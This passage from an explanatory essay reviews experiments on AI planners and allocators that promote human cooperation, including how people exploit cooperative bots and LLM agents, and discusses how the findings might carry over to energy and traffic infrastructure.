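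A last experiment tested whether the benefits fade as people learn the system. The same groups played three games in a row, for a total of about 80 rounds. The amount players kept grew from the first game to the third under the new learned allocator and shrank under the proportional rule. This is encouraging, but the players were strangers who couldn't talk to one another, so they had little chance in 80 rounds to discover and share ways to game the allocator.

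### Keeping defectors among cooperators

An earlier DeepMind experiment also supported leniency, though its planner influenced who interacted with whom and had no money to distribute. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes a game among 16 players connected in a network. In each of 15 rounds, a player could cooperate, which cost $0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour $0.10, or defect, which cost nothing. The planner then recommended links to make or break, and players could refuse.

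| Planner | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|
| None (fixed network) | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 57.0% |
| Rule that clusters cooperators together | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 77.7% |

Groups started at 69.5% on average, and only the learned planner improved on that. It almost always recommended breaking links between two defectors, and it moved defectors into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators. This differs from the intuitive approach of clustering cooperators, which protects them and leaves defectors with one another.

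A small neighbourhood limits what a defector can take. Someone with three cooperative neighbours gains $0.30 a round by defecting, while someone with ten would gain $1.00. Even so, defectors never earned less on average than cooperators, so the planner can't have increased cooperation by making defection unprofitable. McKee and colleagues suggest that people cooperated partly because they wanted to be fair or to conform to their neighbours.

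A simple rule derived from this planner produced about as much cooperation as the neural network did. The probability that the rule recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector rises from about 5% in the first round to 72% in the last. Cooperation fell under planners that made the network of links just as dense, or denser, without regard to who had defected, so the extra links alone don't explain the result.

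Both DeepMind studies favour reducing how much defectors can take rather than banning them permanently, but they differ on isolation. The pool allocator cut defectors off completely for a few rounds, while the network planner kept them in contact with people who would set a good example. This may be because a defector in the pool game can drain a resource that everyone needs, while one in the network game can harm only their own neighbours.

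### Whether people exploit a cooperative machine

Leniency is risky if people see a generous machine as an easy target. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, tested whether they do with a one-off game. The first player chooses whether to trust the second. If the first player does, the second can split 140 points equally or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

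In the United States, 75% of second players split the points when their partner was a person, but only 34% did so when it was an AI. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%, a gap that was not statistically significant. Among people who had taken advantage of a cooperative AI in this game or a similar one, Japanese participants rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, and American participants rated theirs at 0.7.

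The data don't fully support the paper's conclusion that such exploitation is absent in Japan, because a ten-point gap in a sample of this size could easily be real. The evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States is much stronger, so a coordinator tuned to drivers in one country could be too trusting or too strict in another.

Taking points from an AI partner also harmed no human, whereas cheating an allocator takes from the other people who use it. That may make people more reluctant to cheat, if they think of it. The JFK taxi drivers who bought places in the queue did so even though they knew who was waiting behind them.

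In repeated games, people can exploit a program more as they gain experience with it. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had Americans play ten rounds with a program, but told half of them it was a person. Participants cooperated less when they believed their partner was a bot. When the bot always cooperated, their willingness to cooperate also declined over the rounds, compared with participants who thought it was human.

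Cooperation stayed high when the program played tit for tat, copying the participant's previous move. In a second game, played with a real person, people who had faced tit for tat cooperated more than those who had faced random play, and people who had faced a bot cooperated less than those who thought they had faced a human. A coordinator that people can exploit could therefore do some harm outside its own system.

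Language-model agents give a similar picture. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 students in China play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Some played with other students and some with GPT-4 agents, with a new partner in each of ten rounds. The two players exchanged messages before choosing. The agents had one of three personas:

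- Selfless agents (which the paper calls "cooperative") tried to help their partner and almost always cooperated.
- Selfish agents looked after only themselves and mostly defected.
- Fair agents weighed both sides' interests, with slightly more weight on their own, and usually cooperated.

Students who knew their partner was a machine cooperated about as much as those with human partners only when the agent was fair. They cooperated less with selfless agents and least with selfish ones. Students who played with fair agents also expected more cooperation from other participants than any other group did.

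Fair agents sometimes broke a promise to cooperate, and the students cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. This doesn't show that a grid operator should break promises, because the three personas differed in many other ways, and Wang and colleagues note that their findings are correlations. The safer lesson is that people respond better to a machine that will stop cooperating than to one that keeps cooperating whatever they do.

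A machine label may matter less in groups. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which three people and a bot contributed to a common fund over ten rounds. Players saw only anonymous group-level results, and the group's behaviour predicted their cooperation regardless of whether the experimenters had labelled the bot as a human or an AI.

In all of these games the machine was a fellow player, not a coordinator that decides what everyone gets. The participants in the pool game knew their allocator only as "a manager", so that study can't show whether they would have tested its tolerance for defection more if they had known it was an AI.

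### How far the results carry over to infrastructure

A player in these experiments who kept a whole offer of 50 points gained only £0.40, whereas the Lincoln paper mill received $379,016 by inflating its baseline, enough to pay lawyers and engineers to study the rules. A brief exclusion that deters someone from taking £0.40 may not deter a company that makes more from one successful manipulation than it loses during five rounds without payment. Exclusions would have to be longer for participants who stood to gain more.

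The players also had fixed identities, so a person who had lost four rounds could not come back under another name, as someone with several fake accounts could.

Players in the pool game also couldn't plan together, because they had no way to message or pay one another. Players who could share their takings afterwards might take turns, with one member keeping everything whenever the pool was full and the others supporting that member while he or she was excluded. Real users can make such plans, as the log-offs at Reagan National showed.

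None of the participants had an obvious reason to sabotage the game, but the simple rule would offer some protection against one who did. If the other three keep returning 71%, a saboteur who keeps everything lowers the pool from 200 to 150 once and then receives nothing more. The saboteur's motive doesn't matter, because the rule cuts off the resources needed to do further damage. It would not stop someone who can do damage without receiving anything from the system, such as a person who blocks a robotaxi.

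The allocator also knew exactly what each player had returned, whereas a utility that pays for reduced consumption can only estimate the reduction against a baseline of expected use. Any rule that rewards contributions in proportion will reward false ones in the same way, so it cannot be fair unless contributions are measured accurately.

Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the pool game, warned in 2025 that learned mechanisms and the process of training them may not withstand strategic behaviour. People who know that their choices will train the allocator may try to influence what it learns, as in algorithmic collective action. The researchers said that AI-designed mechanisms were not ready for real-world use.

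Players in the pool game started with equal means, unlike households and factories. Tacchetti and colleagues describe another experiment in which one player received 10 coins a round and the other three as few as 2. An allocator trained to win the players' votes compared what each player contributed with what they had, and withheld money from those who gave a small share. A demand response program could do the same, so that a household that switches off its only air conditioner isn't treated as a defector just because a factory easily made a much larger cut.

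Real users also share many resources at once. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) simulated 50 agents who each belonged to several overlapping pools. Equal sharing again led to collapse. Proportional sharing kept about half of the agents cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65, because defectors who ran out of resources could never cooperate again. On networks where a few agents had many connections, a learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% and lowered the Gini coefficient to about 0.3.

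Its policy treated agents differently depending on how many connections they had. Those with few connections needed protection from running out, those in the middle responded to rewards for contributing, and the best-connected had to share more. No humans took part. The planner was hard to train, failing in all eight attempts without guidance, but it succeeded in seven of eight when it began by imitating fixed rules, including one based on the rule from the pool game.

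Perhaps the greatest difference is that an excluded player lost a few pence and could wait. A household can't go without electricity for five days because it ignored a request, and a city can't ban a nurse from the road for taking the faster route. Temporary exclusion is better suited to extras such as discounts, bonus payments and priority. If a driver keeps charging a car after agreeing to wait, a utility could withhold the off-peak discount for the next five evenings, then restore it automatically, with no appeal needed. An honest driver whose charger had lost its connection would lose only those five discounts.
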